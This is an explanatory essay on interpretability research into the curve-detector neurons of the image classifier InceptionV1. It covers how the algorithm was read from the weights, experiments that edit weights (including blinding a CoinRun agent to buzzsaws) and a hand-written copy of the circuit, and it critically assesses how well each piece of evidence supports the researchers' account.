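# Editing and hand-writing weights to test the curve-detector circuits of InceptionV1

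## The curve detectors and the algorithm read from their weights

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that researchers at Google published in 2014. It sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, the large collection of labelled pictures it was trained on. It has about 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to examine one at a time, and in 2018 members of a team at OpenAI began investigating how individual neurons work. They studied ten neurons in the network's fifth layer, mixed3b (3b for short), most closely. Each of the ten fires when a patch of the picture contains a curve at a particular angle, and the team calls them curve detectors.

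The results appeared in Circuits, a series in the online machine learning journal Distill. In March 2020, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) set out the research programme, with the curve detectors as its opening example. Later that year, *Curve Detectors*, by Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh, Chris Olah and three co-authors, examined at length what makes the ten neurons fire. In January 2021, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) examined how the network's weights produce that behaviour and presented a small network written by hand to imitate it. The researchers had first expected the whole family to take a week, but it took months.

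The detailed work on these ten neurons was motivated by a dispute over whether the neurons of a trained network track things that people can name. Nearly everyone accepts that early neurons detect edges, but many researchers doubt that later ones detect ears or faces. Curve detectors fall between these cases. Curves are also easy to draw artificially, and their detectors are close enough to the input for a person to trace every connection back to the pixels. The detectors formed without anyone training InceptionV1 to find curves, since its training rewarded correct category names.

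### Neurons, weights and circuits

A neuron in InceptionV1 computes a weighted sum. It multiplies each input by a number, the weight, adds the products together and adds a constant, the bias. The total is the neuron's pre-activation. A function called ReLU then sets negative totals to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so that the output is

activation = max(0, bias + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

where the x's are the outputs of neurons in the layer before. An input with a positive weight excites the neuron and one with a negative weight inhibits it.

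InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same neuron, with the same weights, at every position in the image. One curve detector therefore covers the whole image, whereas a brain would need many thousands of copies. Each curve detector in 3b takes its input from a window five positions wide and five high. Its weights to any one neuron in the previous layer, mixed3a (3a), form a five-by-five grid, which a researcher can display as a small image.

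Olah and colleagues define a feature as a direction in a layer, meaning a weighted combination of its neurons, often just one neuron. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. Their central claim is that people can read circuits as algorithms. They consider this falsifiable because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

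An algorithm is harder to read from the weights of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several different things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, a single weight stands for 25 different connections. The curve detectors appear to have one meaning each, so success with them may not carry over to the rest of the network.

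### What makes the ten neurons fire

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the curve detectors really detect curves:

1. Feature visualization: when a program optimizes an image to make one of the neurons fire as strongly as possible, the image comes out as a curve.
2. Dataset examples: the ImageNet photographs that excite a neuron most contain curves at the expected angle.
3. Synthetic examples: the neurons respond as expected to drawn curves of many angles and radii.
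4. Joint tuning: as an image that excites one detector rotates, that detector gradually stops firing and the next one starts.
5. Feature implementation (circuit-based): a reader can find a curve-detection algorithm in the weights that lead into the detectors.
6. Feature use (circuit-based): the later neurons that draw on the detectors respond to things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
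7. Handwritten circuits (circuit-based): a network whose weights the authors set themselves behaves much like the original.

*Curve Detectors* contains most of the behavioural detail, and most of that concerns a single neuron, number 379 in the layer (3b:379). Its average pre-activation across the dataset is about −200, so it is usually well short of firing. It fires in about 11% of cases, and among those, the frequency falls exponentially as the activation rises.

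In images sampled from across this range, the strongest activations came from clear curves at the neuron's preferred angle, and weak ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Values around zero came mostly from straight lines and pictures without arcs. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred angle, which means that a curve facing the wrong way suppresses the neuron.

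To check this impression, Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had excited the neuron. He used four labels: curve, imperfect curve, opposing curve and unrelated. The labels separated well by activation, but a fair number of the images he had marked as unrelated still made the neuron fire. When the authors visualized what had excited it in those images, many turned out to contain faint curves that he had missed. The authors suggest that in such cases 3b:379 is better at spotting curves than a person. They may be right, but the visualization is built from the features that feed the neuron, which are mostly lines and small curves, so it could also make a curve out of noise. One author's labels for one neuron are little evidence for deciding between these explanations.

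Another problem with the counts is that most of the images labelled as curves fall in the range where 3b:379 fires weakly or not at all, because strong activations are so rare. The authors attribute this at least partly to labelling error and the rarity of clear curves, and for the same reason they gave no figures for precision and recall, the usual measures of a detector. They instead used the contribution to expected value, which multiplies each level of activation by how often it occurs. An activation of 500 that occurs once in a thousand cases contributes 0.5 to the neuron's average output, and an activation of 5 that occurs once in twenty contributes 0.25. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of 3b:379's output. The authors attribute the rest to mislabelled images and to noisy ones that make the neuron misfire. But 45% is a large remainder, so the figure is much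 stronger evidence that the neuron mainly detects curves than that it detects nothing else.

Drawn stimuli give cleaner results. The authors drew curves in every orientation and over a wide range of radii, and recorded the response to each. The best curves excited the detectors by as much as 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Colour, brightness and whether the shape was filled in made little difference. Straight edges at the right angle produced a partial response, which makes sense if an edge is seen as a curve of infinite radius. Sharp angles excited a detector when one side lay along the tangent of its preferred curve, and the response grew as the authors rounded the corner.

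In the same drawings, tiny changes in orientation or radius, hardly visible to a person, moved the activation by several standard deviations within the region where the neuron should fire. The authors therefore call the detectors fragile. "Fires for curves near this angle" is a fair summary of the neuron's average behaviour, but it doesn't reliably predict the exact output on a given picture.

Together, the ten neurons cover the circle of orientations unevenly, each with a bell-shaped response around its own preferred angle. There are two wide gaps and some smaller ones, which neurons that respond to curves in two different orientations partly fill. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later found more curve detectors that the first study had missed.

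### What an optimized image can show

*Curve Detectors* bases its claim that curves cause the neurons to fire on feature visualization and attribution. Photographs alone cannot establish this. Many of the pictures that excite 3b:379 most are of clocks, and a clock detector would have passed several of the tests on photographs.

Feature visualization repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image to raise a neuron's activation, so everything in the finished image is there because it helped raise the activation. For 3b:379, the image shows a curve with contrasting colours on its two sides, not the hands and numerals one would expect if the neuron depended on clocks. It also shows some short lines perpendicular to the curve. The authors call this oddity combing and have several explanations for it, but don't favour any of them.

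Attribution measures how much each neuron in 3a contributes to 3b:379 on a particular photograph. The authors multiply each neuron's activation by its weight to 3b:379, then use feature visualization to turn the results into an image. In photographs that excite 3b:379, this method brings out the curves.

This is good evidence that a curve is enough to make the neuron fire, but much weaker evidence that nothing else does, because optimization searches for the strongest response and could miss a second kind of stimulus that excites the neuron moderately. The researchers tried to guard against this by rewarding the program for producing varied images, and still got curves every time. A second, equally strong trigger is therefore unlikely, but weaker ones remain possible, so they also went through the photographs.

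An optimized image also doesn't show how the neuron computes its response. The experiment changes the input and records the output. Any wiring with the same peak response would give the same result, so one has to examine the weights to find the actual wiring.

### From edges to curves

The algorithm begins with Gabor filters, which respond to an edge or stripe at one angle in a very small patch. They appear in the first layer of practically every network trained on photographs. A single Gabor filter's response depends on the exact position of the edge and on which side of it is dark. Neurons in the second layer combine several filters of similar angle, including pairs with light and dark exchanged, so they keep responding when the edge shifts a little or its contrast reverses. This must be part of why brightness has so little effect on the curve detectors in later layers.

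Gabor filters feed proto-lines, which are rough precursors of line detectors. Proto-lines feed line detectors and early curve detectors. The curve detectors in layer 3b combine lines and early curves into larger, cleaner curves with a radius of around 60 pixels.

At each of these steps, the weights from a simpler shape to a more complex one are positive where the simpler shape lies along the tangent of the complex one. For example, an arc shaped like an opening parenthesis runs vertically at its midpoint, on the left of the window. A vertical line there is evidence for the arc, so the vertical-line detector has a positive weight at that position. Near the top, the arc leans to the right, and the positive weights belong to detectors for lines that lean the same way. Near the bottom, the lean reverses. The weighted sum is large if all of these detectors fire in the right places, but their weights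 are close to zero or negative in the wrong places.

Early curve detectors fit the rule even better. A short piece of a large arc is a gentle curve facing the same way, so an early detector of the same orientation should fire at every point along the arc. Olah and colleagues printed the five-by-five grid of weights between an early and a later detector of the same orientation and found a curve of strong positive weights, surrounded by small negative weights and zeros. When the early detector was rotated slightly relative to the later one, the positive weights were often larger towards the end of the arc that the early detector matched better.

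Line detectors alone cannot distinguish curves that bend in opposite directions. An opening and a closing parenthesis are both vertical at their midpoints, so a vertical-line detector placed there responds to either. The early curve detectors can distinguish them, and the network uses this through negative weights from early detectors of the opposing orientation to the 3b neuron, again all along the tangent.

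The negative weights could also explain why early curve detectors in 3a respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, while the detectors in 3b do not. The authors call this weak response an echo. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early detector gives 1 for its own curve and 0.2 for the opposite one, and that a 3b neuron adds the early detector of its own orientation and subtracts the opposing one. For the 3b neuron's own curve, the result is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. For the opposite curve, it is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, which ReLU turns into zero, removing the echo. This strongly negative sum also matches what the authors had observed in 3b:379 for curves facing the wrong way.

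### Ten rotated copies

A full description of all this for ten detectors would be very long if each had its own design. They share one. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe the detectors as rotated copies of a single feature, and borrow the word equivariance from mathematics for the pattern. A function f is equivariant if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

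Here x is a patch of the image, f(x) is the list of the ten detectors' activations, and g is a rotation by a tenth of a turn. Rotating the patch by this amount moves every activation one place along the list.

The weights have a matching symmetry. If T is a rotation that takes each feature to its neighbour in the family, then the weights from feature a to feature b equal those from T(a) to T(b), with the five-by-five grid turned by the same amount. Apart from that turn, the weights depend only on the angle between the two features. Ten early curve detectors and ten later ones are connected by a hundred grids, and the symmetry reduces the number a person has to understand to ten. It gives similar reductions for lines and other shapes in the earlier layers. For the curve circuit as a whole, equivariance reduces what a person has to understand by a factor of about fifty.

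The symmetry is approximate. To illustrate it, Olah and colleagues picked four curve detectors at right angles for their clean weights and even spacing, and they warn that one member of a family may have slightly different wiring, or a small exception, that the general description would miss. They also tested a prediction by training a new network, loosely modelled on InceptionV1, in which half of the neurons had to come in sixteen rotated copies. It classified images very badly, but curve detectors formed in the corresponding layer. This is decent evidence that such a network naturally learns rotated curve detectors, but it has little bearing on whether the account of InceptionV1's own weights is complete.

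### The small weights

Olah and colleagues found nothing in the circuit to suggest that the detectors also fire for something other than curves, but they do not understand the role of many smaller weights. They acknowledge that the detectors may in rare cases fire for another kind of stimulus, and conclude only that any such stimuli are rare or have a weaker effect.

The gap comes partly from the method. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) explain that they generally look at a neuron's largest weights because the rest form a long tail, too long to inspect in practice. They do not know how much that tail matters, but they think it could be important.

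The printed grids also simplify the connection between 3a and the curve detectors, which passes through a narrow intermediate layer with its own ReLU. The grids are made by multiplying together the weights into and out of that layer and ignoring the ReLU. Voss and colleagues show how multiplying out weights can mislead. Fine texture two layers back can excite or inhibit certain boundary-detecting neurons in 3b, depending on where the texture lies. In the multiplied-out weights the two effects cancel, and the texture seems to have no influence. They report no such cancellation for the curve detectors, whose excitation and inhibition visibly follow the arc.

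The tail of small weights is the more serious problem. A single small weight hardly matters, but a neuron in 3b has thousands of inputs, and many small weights acting in the same direction could add up to an effect that inspecting only the large weights would miss.

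## Editing weights inside a trained network

Looking at the weights cannot settle how much the small ones matter, but changing some of them might. Olah and colleagues gave weight edits as their example of how an experiment could refute a claim about a circuit. They wanted neural network research to work like a natural science, but thought a whole network's behaviour was so complicated that reliably true statements about it were very hard to make. A circuit is small enough for exact statements. They accepted that these cover far less than statements about the whole model, but hoped that people could eventually build the larger statements from the smaller ones.

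Anyone with a copy of InceptionV1 can change any of its weights, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. It is harder to find an edit whose result would be evidence for or against the account of how the curve detectors work.

### What follows from arithmetic alone

Because a neuron's pre-activation is a weighted sum, the immediate effect of an edit is easy to calculate. If an experimenter adds Δwᵢ to each weight wᵢ and leaves the earlier layers alone, the earlier neurons' activations aᵢ stay the same and the pre-activation z changes by

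Δz = Σ Δwᵢaᵢ

Take combing, the curve detectors' weak extra response to short lines perpendicular to the curve, and suppose that someone wants to remove it. The following numbers are invented. A detector has a bias of −4. Early curve detectors have an activation of 2 at five positions along the arc, each with a weight of 0.6. Detectors of perpendicular lines have an activation of 1 at two positions, each with a weight of 0.3. The pre-activation is

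−4 + (5 × 2 × 0.6) + (2 × 1 × 0.3) = 2.6

Setting the perpendicular weights to zero lowers the response to 2.0 for a curve with perpendicular lines. A plain curve gives 2.0 both before and after the edit, so the edit removes combing (the extra response to perpendicular lines) and leaves the response to curves intact.

Because of ReLU, an edit can change the output by less than it changes the pre-activation. If the curve is fainter and the early detectors reach only 1.2, the pre-activation is 0.2 before the edit and −0.4 after it. The output then falls by 0.2 rather than 0.6, and the neuron stops firing.

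These results would hold for any neuron with these numbers, whatever it detected. Olah and colleagues note that statements about the behaviour of a small enough circuit become mathematical reasoning. So a correct prediction of this kind is not evidence for the account.

A prediction that relies on the names people have given to the neurons can fail. For example, someone might predict that the edit will stop the detector's extra response to the spokes of a wheel in a photograph. This assumes that the inputs with a weight of 0.3 respond to perpendicular lines in photographs, and that no other inputs carry the same information. If the inputs with a weight of 0.3 also respond to some texture, the edit will change the detector's output on pictures where the experimenter expected no change.

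Predictions about an edit's effects are more likely to be wrong further from the edit. A change in a curve detector passes to the neurons that detect circles and spirals, then through several more layers to the output categories. ReLU can erase the change on the way, and other neurons can supply the same information. In the 2020 conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers. Those layers contain only about a thousand neurons, so the team understood roughly a quarter of the rest. It could predict an edit's effect on the curve detectors from neurons it mostly understood, but the effect on classification also depended on many neurons it didn't understand well.

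### Combing as a candidate

The team that studied the curve detectors listed circuit editing among the techniques that came out of the work, as a way to ablate part of a neuron's behaviour. The researchers had also built a prototype that traced the curves in a photograph by visualizing what excited the detectors, but the tracings had unwanted lines sticking out from the edges. They thought they could probably remove these lines by editing the detectors' circuits, but they did not present edited weights or compare tracings from before and after an edit.

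An edit of this kind would be interesting for another reason, which is that nobody knows why combing exists. The researchers offered four explanations:

- Many curves in the modern world come with perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face.
- Combing may let the network use curve detectors to help detect fur.
- Perpendicular lines may provide contrast. The detectors respond most negatively to curves facing the wrong way, so a strong change of orientation next to the curve may count in its favour.
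- Combing may be a side effect of a convenient way to build the detectors.

A curve detector has to distinguish a single strong curve from a patch of repeated stripes, so lines running parallel to the curve should lower the detector's input sum. Negative weights from parallel-line detectors would do this, but a very stripy patch could then push the sum down without limit. The curve detector could instead have a small positive weight from a perpendicular-line detector that parallel lines inhibit. Parallel lines would then lower the sum by removing this excitation, and could lower it by no more than the excitation had added. The researchers call this capped inhibition. The positive weight would also cause real perpendicular lines to excite the curve detector.

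Removing the combing could help distinguish between these explanations. If the combing helps with wheels and clocks, the network should get worse at those categories. If it helps with fur, later fur detectors should respond less. If it is part of a mechanism for rejecting stripes, the curve detectors should get worse at telling a curve from a striped patch.

Some evidence already counts against the narrowest explanations of combing. It appears in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, where fur presumably matters much less than in ImageNet with its many dog breeds. It also appears in line detectors and in practically every shape that networks build from lines. The researchers mention weak evidence from a macaque as well. Another team used a process similar to feature visualization on a neuron in the animal's visual cortex, and one of the images that excited the neuron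 most was a circular shape with lines protruding from it. Combing therefore looks more like a side effect of how networks build shapes than a feature for detecting clocks.

Removing the combing effect completely would probably take more than one edit. InceptionV1's third convolutional layer contains neurons that respond to a line with several shorter lines sticking out of it, and the network uses them to build later curve detectors. Zeroing the weights from perpendicular lines to the curve detectors in 3b would not remove any combing that comes through these earlier neurons.

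### One displayed weight, many connections

Even a single edit in 3b is harder than the arithmetic suggests, because most of the weights in the published diagrams don't exist as separate numbers in the network. Each combines the weights into and out of the narrow layer between 3a and the curve detectors. A 1×1 convolution, which combines neurons at a single position, leads into that layer, and a 5×5 convolution leads out of it. For neuron i in 3a, detector j and position p, the displayed weight is

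Dᵢⱼ(p) = Σₖ Vᵢₖ Wₖⱼ(p)

where Vᵢₖ is the weight from neuron i to intermediate neuron k, and Wₖⱼ(p) is the weight from there to the detector.

As another invented example of this sharing, suppose that 100 neurons feed 10 intermediate ones, which feed 50 neurons in the next layer. With 25 weights for each pair of neurons, a complete set of diagrams would show 100 × 50 × 25 = 125,000 weights. The network would store only 1,000 weights for the first step and 12,500 for the second, so nobody could set all the displayed weights independently.

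In the combing example, one intermediate neuron might carry both signals, with a weight of 2 from the early curve detector and 1 from the perpendicular-line detector. If its weight to the curve detector is 0.3, the products are 0.6 and 0.3, as before. An experimenter could remove the combing by setting the neuron's outgoing weight of 0.3 to zero at the two positions with perpendicular lines. But if those positions lie on the arc, this also removes two of the five contributions from early curves. A plain curve now gives −4 + (3 × 2 × 0.6) = −0.4, so the detector no longer fires for it.

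The experimenter could instead set the weight of 1 in the first step to zero. The response to a plain curve then stays at 2.0, but every other neuron that draws on the same intermediate neuron also loses its input from perpendicular lines, at all 25 positions. Such side effects are probably common, because the intermediate neurons compress a lot of information and, according to *Visualizing Weights*, are often polysemantic.

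An experimenter could get around this by spreading the change across many intermediate neurons and searching for the combination closest to the intended edit. They could also leave the stored weights alone and subtract the unwanted contribution from the detector's pre-activation while the network runs. The subtraction affects only one detector, but it relies on the displayed weights, which ignore the intermediate layer's ReLU. If that ReLU has already blocked the signal on a given image, the subtraction would remove a contribution the detector never received.

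If an edit to a displayed weight has an unexpected result, the account of the circuit may be wrong, or the edit may have disturbed other connections. This ambiguity weakens the claim that circuits are easy to falsify. The experimenter has to calculate the edit's side effects beforehand and include them in the prediction.

### The dog-head circuit

Removing a whole neuron avoids the problem, because the edit is meant to cut all of the neuron's outgoing connections. Olah reported this kind of edit to InceptionV1, in a circuit several layers above the curve detectors.

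ImageNet includes around a hundred breeds of dog, and the network has many neurons for recognizing them. Olah and colleagues describe two mirrored pathways that run through three layers, one for dog heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step the pathways inhibit each other, which sharpens the difference between them. Neurons in the next layer combine the two and respond to a head facing either way. The spatial layout of the weights is also sensible, since a detector for right-facing heads excites a detector for a right-facing head and neck only where the head belongs, on the right. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had produced this structure, because the network could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

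The researchers planned a later article that would examine the circuit in depth and test their theory by editing the weights. None of the nine articles in the Circuits series is about this circuit, but Olah reported a result in the slides of his 2020 talk. Addressing how the researchers knew they weren't fooling themselves, he wrote that dropping the right-facing head-and-neck detector causes the network to misclassify animals facing right.

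This is what the account predicts, and the prediction could easily have failed because it concerns the category names, many layers after the edit. But the slides contain no error rates, so they don't show how large the effect was or whether animals facing left were unaffected. The size matters because the authors had also noted more direct routes from parts of a head to the later detectors, which bypass both pathways. With those routes intact, the account predicts only a partial loss of accuracy, and a total loss would be a reason to doubt it.

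Removing a neuron also tests the neuron's role more than its connections. Cutting only the negative weights between the two pathways would be a harder test of the claim that they inhibit each other. If they do, an image with heads facing both ways should then excite the combined neurons more than before.

A similar test of the curve circuit would be to cut the negative weights from early detectors of the opposite orientation. The echo (the weak response to curves facing the wrong way) should then return. In the invented example used earlier, the sum for an opposite curve would rise from −0.8 to 0.2, and the neuron would fire. This would be a better test than removing the combing, because it follows from the explanation of what the negative weights are for. Olah (2023) looks back on the tests of the curve detectors in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, and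 the most demanding one he mentions is rewriting the whole circuit from scratch.

### Blinding a game-playing agent

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports measured results from hand-editing a different network, an agent that plays CoinRun. In this video game, the player must dodge hazards and reach a coin in randomly generated levels. Cammarata, who had done much of the work on the curve detectors, developed the editing method and suggested trying it on this agent. The paper calls the method a primitive form of circuit editing.

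They first found which activations in the network's third convolutional layer raised or lowered its estimate of the chance of success. They reduced these to a few directions in the layer and named each by looking at the game images that activated it most. One corresponded to buzzsaws, which are stationary obstacles, and another to enemies moving left.

To blind the agent to a feature with direction v, they constructed the matrix

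P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

and multiplied the next layer's weights by it at every position. Since Pv = 0, any activity along v now contributes nothing to the next layer, while activity at right angles to v passes through unchanged. Each direction consisted almost entirely of one channel (a single neuron repeated across the image), so the edit came close to setting all of that channel's outgoing weights to zero.

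If the features were named correctly, the edited agents should collide with the chosen hazard and otherwise play as before. The researchers ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed. They also ran the original agent on levels with invisible buzzsaws. The table gives the percentage of levels that ended in each kind of failure.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
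|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The buzzsaw edit made collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common and did not increase any other kind of failure. This is strong evidence that the feature carries information about buzzsaws and that the agent uses it to avoid them, because general damage to the network would have increased other kinds of failure too.

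The other edit was less selective. It made collisions with enemies moving left about 29 times as common, but collisions with enemies moving right also rose eightfold. Hilton and colleagues point out that enemies can change direction, so the agent may fail to see one moving left and hit it after it turns right. That is plausible, but the feature also carrying some information about enemies moving right would produce the same figures.

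When the buzzsaws are made invisible, the agent fails on 32.20% of levels, so the edit produced only about 39% of the increase in failures that complete blindness to them would cause. Repeating the procedure could not raise this share beyond about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities. "Understanding RL Vision" concludes that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which the paper's analysis had not found.

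Their account of the buzzsaw feature was therefore correct but incomplete, and they could measure how much it left out. To find out how much the small weights in the curve circuit matter, an experimenter could similarly remove the contributions of the large weights that the account of that circuit explains, show the network a curve, and measure how much the detector's pre-activation still rises.

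## Writing a curve-detecting network by hand

An edit to InceptionV1 tests one neuron or connection at a time. To test their whole account at once, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues wrote the weights of a second network by hand in *Curve Circuits*, using the core ideas they had found in the trained weights. They call the new network an "artificial artificial neural network" and refer to InceptionV1's neurons as natural.

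Olah made the hand-written network and Cammarata expanded it for the article. A version already existed ten months earlier, in March 2020, when *Zoom In* listed it among its arguments for the curve detectors. The circuit that the network imitates has about 50,000 parameters (weights and biases). In a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that the largest circuit he and his colleagues had carefully understood probably had about that many.

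### A program that fills in the weights

Olah used a small Python program, which he mentions in the slides of his 2020 talk, to set the 50,000 weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. The program used the same steps, rotated copies and positive weights along the tangent that the researchers had found in InceptionV1.

Rules like these fit into very little code. The formulas below are an illustration, not Olah's own program. In the first layer, a Gabor filter is a wave that fades out away from its centre, so its weight at a pixel with coordinates (x, y) is

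w(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2s²) · cos(2πu / λ)

where s sets the size of the filter, λ the width of its stripes, and u is the pixel's distance from the centre, measured across the stripes. Changing the direction in which the program measures u gives the same filter at another angle.

For the last step, suppose that a curve detector looks for an arc passing through its five-by-five window. At position p, the weights from a line detector and from an early curve detector could be

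w_line(p) = A · g(p) · cos 2(φ − τ(p))

w_curve(p) = B · g(p) · cos(ψ − ν(p))

Here g(p) is 1 on the arc and falls towards zero away from it. The line detector prefers the angle φ, and τ(p) is the angle of the arc's tangent at p. The early curve detector prefers curves facing the direction ψ, and ν(p) is the direction the arc faces at p. A and B set the overall strength.

A line along the tangent gets the full weight A, and a line 45 degrees from it gets zero. An early curve facing the same way as the arc gets B, and one facing the opposite way gets −B, an inhibition that removes the echo. The first formula doubles the angle because a line looks the same after half a turn, whereas a curve faces the opposite way.

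To make the other nine detectors, the program rotates the arc by 36 degrees at a time and recalculates the weights. Connecting ten early curve detectors to ten later ones takes 10 × 10 × 25 = 2,500 weights, and the program calculates them all from B and the arc's radius and thickness.

Writing the network by hand therefore took far fewer decisions than its 50,000 parameters suggest. Equivariance alone reduces the number of values to choose by a factor of about fifty, to roughly 1,000, and using a formula for each kind of connection reduces it much further. This makes the success more convincing in one respect, because someone with only a few numbers to choose can't easily adjust the copy until it happens to match the original. But such a copy tests only the broad pattern of the weights, because it leaves out the long tail of small, irregular weights that the researchers did not understand.

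### How independent the copy was

Olah calls the work a "clean room reimplementation" in his slides. The term comes from software engineering, where one team studies a program and writes down what it does, and a second team, which has never seen the code, writes a new program from that description. If the new program works, the description must have contained everything the second team needed.

Olah did not look at InceptionV1's weights while he was setting the new ones, so he could not copy them directly. But he already knew the circuit well. According to the credits in *Curve Circuits*, he developed the earliest understanding of how lines and edges build the curve detectors. He had seen the diagrams many times and could have remembered details missing from the written account. In a stricter test, someone who had never studied the circuit would set the weights from the published description.

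Gabor filters are standard tools in vision, and a competent engineer could probably use them to build some sort of curve detector without knowing about InceptionV1. So the fact that the hand-written neurons respond to curves is weak evidence that anyone understood the trained network. Stronger evidence has to come from how closely they match the natural neurons, including in behavior that an engineer would have no reason to build in.

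### The comparison on drawn curves

The researchers tested both sets of detectors on drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, and found that the artificial neurons "approximate the natural ones". Olah's slides also show the two sets side by side, but don't include a measure of how well they agree.

"Approximate" is vague, so a measure of similarity would help. If the responses of a natural neuron and its copy had a correlation of 0.9, for instance, the copy would account for 81% of the variation in the natural neuron's responses. The source of the other 19% would also matter. If the copy accepts a slightly wider range of angles than the original, its algorithm is right but a setting is slightly off. If their responses differ for particular kinds of curve, that would suggest the copy is missing a part.

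The natural detectors are fragile, reacting sharply to tiny changes in a drawn curve, and it would be interesting to test whether the copy is too. If it is, the cause is probably something the two networks share, such as the coarse grid of positions in the later layers. If the copy responds smoothly, the most likely cause is the irregular weights that it leaves out.

Plain drawn curves also can't reveal every difference. The illustrative formula for lines gives a perpendicular line a weight of −A, so it inhibits the curve detector. In InceptionV1, a perpendicular line weakly excites the detector, which is the combing effect. The invented detector from the previous section gives 2.0 for a plain curve and 2.6 for a curve with perpendicular lines, such as the rim of a wheel with spokes. A copy whose weights from the perpendicular lines are −0.3 instead of 0.3 would give the same output for every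 plain curve, but only 1.4 for the curve with perpendicular lines.

### Colour and texture

The hand-written network has one known shortfall: unlike the natural detectors, it is not robust to colour and texture.

In his 2023 talk, Olah showed an example of wiring that probably contributes to this robustness. InceptionV1 has many neurons that detect a contrast between colours, and it uses them to build lines. A network without them can miss a curve. For example, if its first filters only add up the red, green and blue values at each pixel, a pure red area and a pure green area of the same intensity have the same total. The filters then find no edge between the two areas, and no later layer can recover it.

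Texture is probably the harder part. Cammarata studied how the shape neurons incorporate increasingly sophisticated texture neurons from one layer to the next, so InceptionV1 handles texture across the whole circuit. A patch of fur or grass contains short edges at many angles, some of which lie along the tangent of any given arc. A curve detector has to ignore them, and 3b:379 evidently does so most of the time, since it seldom fires.

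Because each drawing shows only a curve on a plain background, the comparison is a good test of whether the copy responds to the right curves, but it barely tests whether the copy ignores everything else. The described algorithm is therefore enough to detect curves in clean drawings, but the original relies on something more in photographs, which are what InceptionV1 was trained to classify.

### A sufficient algorithm and the one in use

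There is still a good case for treating the copy as strong validation, because almost no setting of 50,000 weights produces curve detectors. Someone who sets them without looking at the original weights, and gets neurons that respond much like the original neurons, has very probably understood something about how the originals work.

A working copy shows that an algorithm is sufficient, but not that the trained network uses that algorithm, or uses only that one. Two networks can give the same outputs by different methods. A copy that used only early curves might match InceptionV1's own detectors equally well on drawings, even though those detectors draw on both lines and early curves.

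In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Neel Nanda calls reverse engineering the weights the gold standard of evidence. He considers causal interventions, which change activations inside a network and record the effect, a little less rigorous but much easier to apply to large models. The hand-written network doesn't fit neatly into either category, since building it tests whether the description derived from InceptionV1's weights is complete enough to build a working copy.

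The best reply to the objection is that the copy imitates InceptionV1's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. It detects the same intermediate shapes, and at each step it has positive weights where the researchers had found them in the trained network. Those trained weights necessarily affect the computation, because a line detector that fires at a position where its weight is large and positive raises the curve detector's pre-activation. So InceptionV1 must be running something like the tangent algorithm, and the copy shows that this algorithm can produce curve detection without the rest of the network.

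The reply is sound, but it doesn't address the word "only". The copy has none of the small weights, so it can't show what they do in the original. Each of its neurons was also designed to have a single meaning. In the 2023 talk, Olah warned that trained networks may store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. He said that until researchers understand how this works, they can't really know what the weights are doing. If InceptionV1's curve detectors carry faint traces of other features, a clean copy would match them on drawings but lack those features.

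An experimenter could test the reply directly with mixed networks, feeding the hand-written early curves into InceptionV1's own weights for the last step, or InceptionV1's early curves into the hand-written last step. If both mixtures detect curves about as well as the two complete circuits, the intermediate shapes are interchangeable. If only the complete circuits work, the resemblance between their steps is more superficial than it looks in the diagrams.

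### Putting the copy into InceptionV1

Speaking to 80,000 Hours about circuits in general, Olah described a stricter test. A researcher sets all the weights to zero, writes in new ones by hand, and splices the result into the original network in place of the part it imitates. *200 COP in MI*, Nanda's list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability, reports that the curve researchers inserted their neurons and "(mostly)" recovered the original performance. It gives no figures, so the remark adds little to the comparison on drawn curves.

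Judging such a test takes three accuracies: with the natural neurons, with those neurons removed, and with the hand-written ones in their place. The share of the loss that the copy recovers is

(hand-written − removed) / (natural − removed)

In an invented example, accuracy is 70% with the natural neurons, 69% after they are removed and 69.8% with the copy. The copy therefore recovers 0.8 of the 1.0 percentage points lost, or 80%. The accuracy after removal is essential to this measure because ten neurons out of 10,000 may make little difference to accuracy. In this example, a copy that did nothing would still keep more than 98% of the original performance.

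Unlike the drawings, a replacement test would show whether the copy works on the colours and textures of real photographs, and whether later neurons can use its output to detect circles and spirals. The experimenter could fairly rescale each hand-written neuron to match the range of the natural one, but retraining the later layers would spoil the test, because they could learn to compensate for the copy's faults.

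### Better copies

*200 COP in MI* also lists the questions of how well a person can hand-code curve detectors, for example with colour included, and how much of the original performance they can recover. Nobody appears to have published an answer. Gorton studied InceptionV1's curve detectors in 2024, but the aim was to find more of them.

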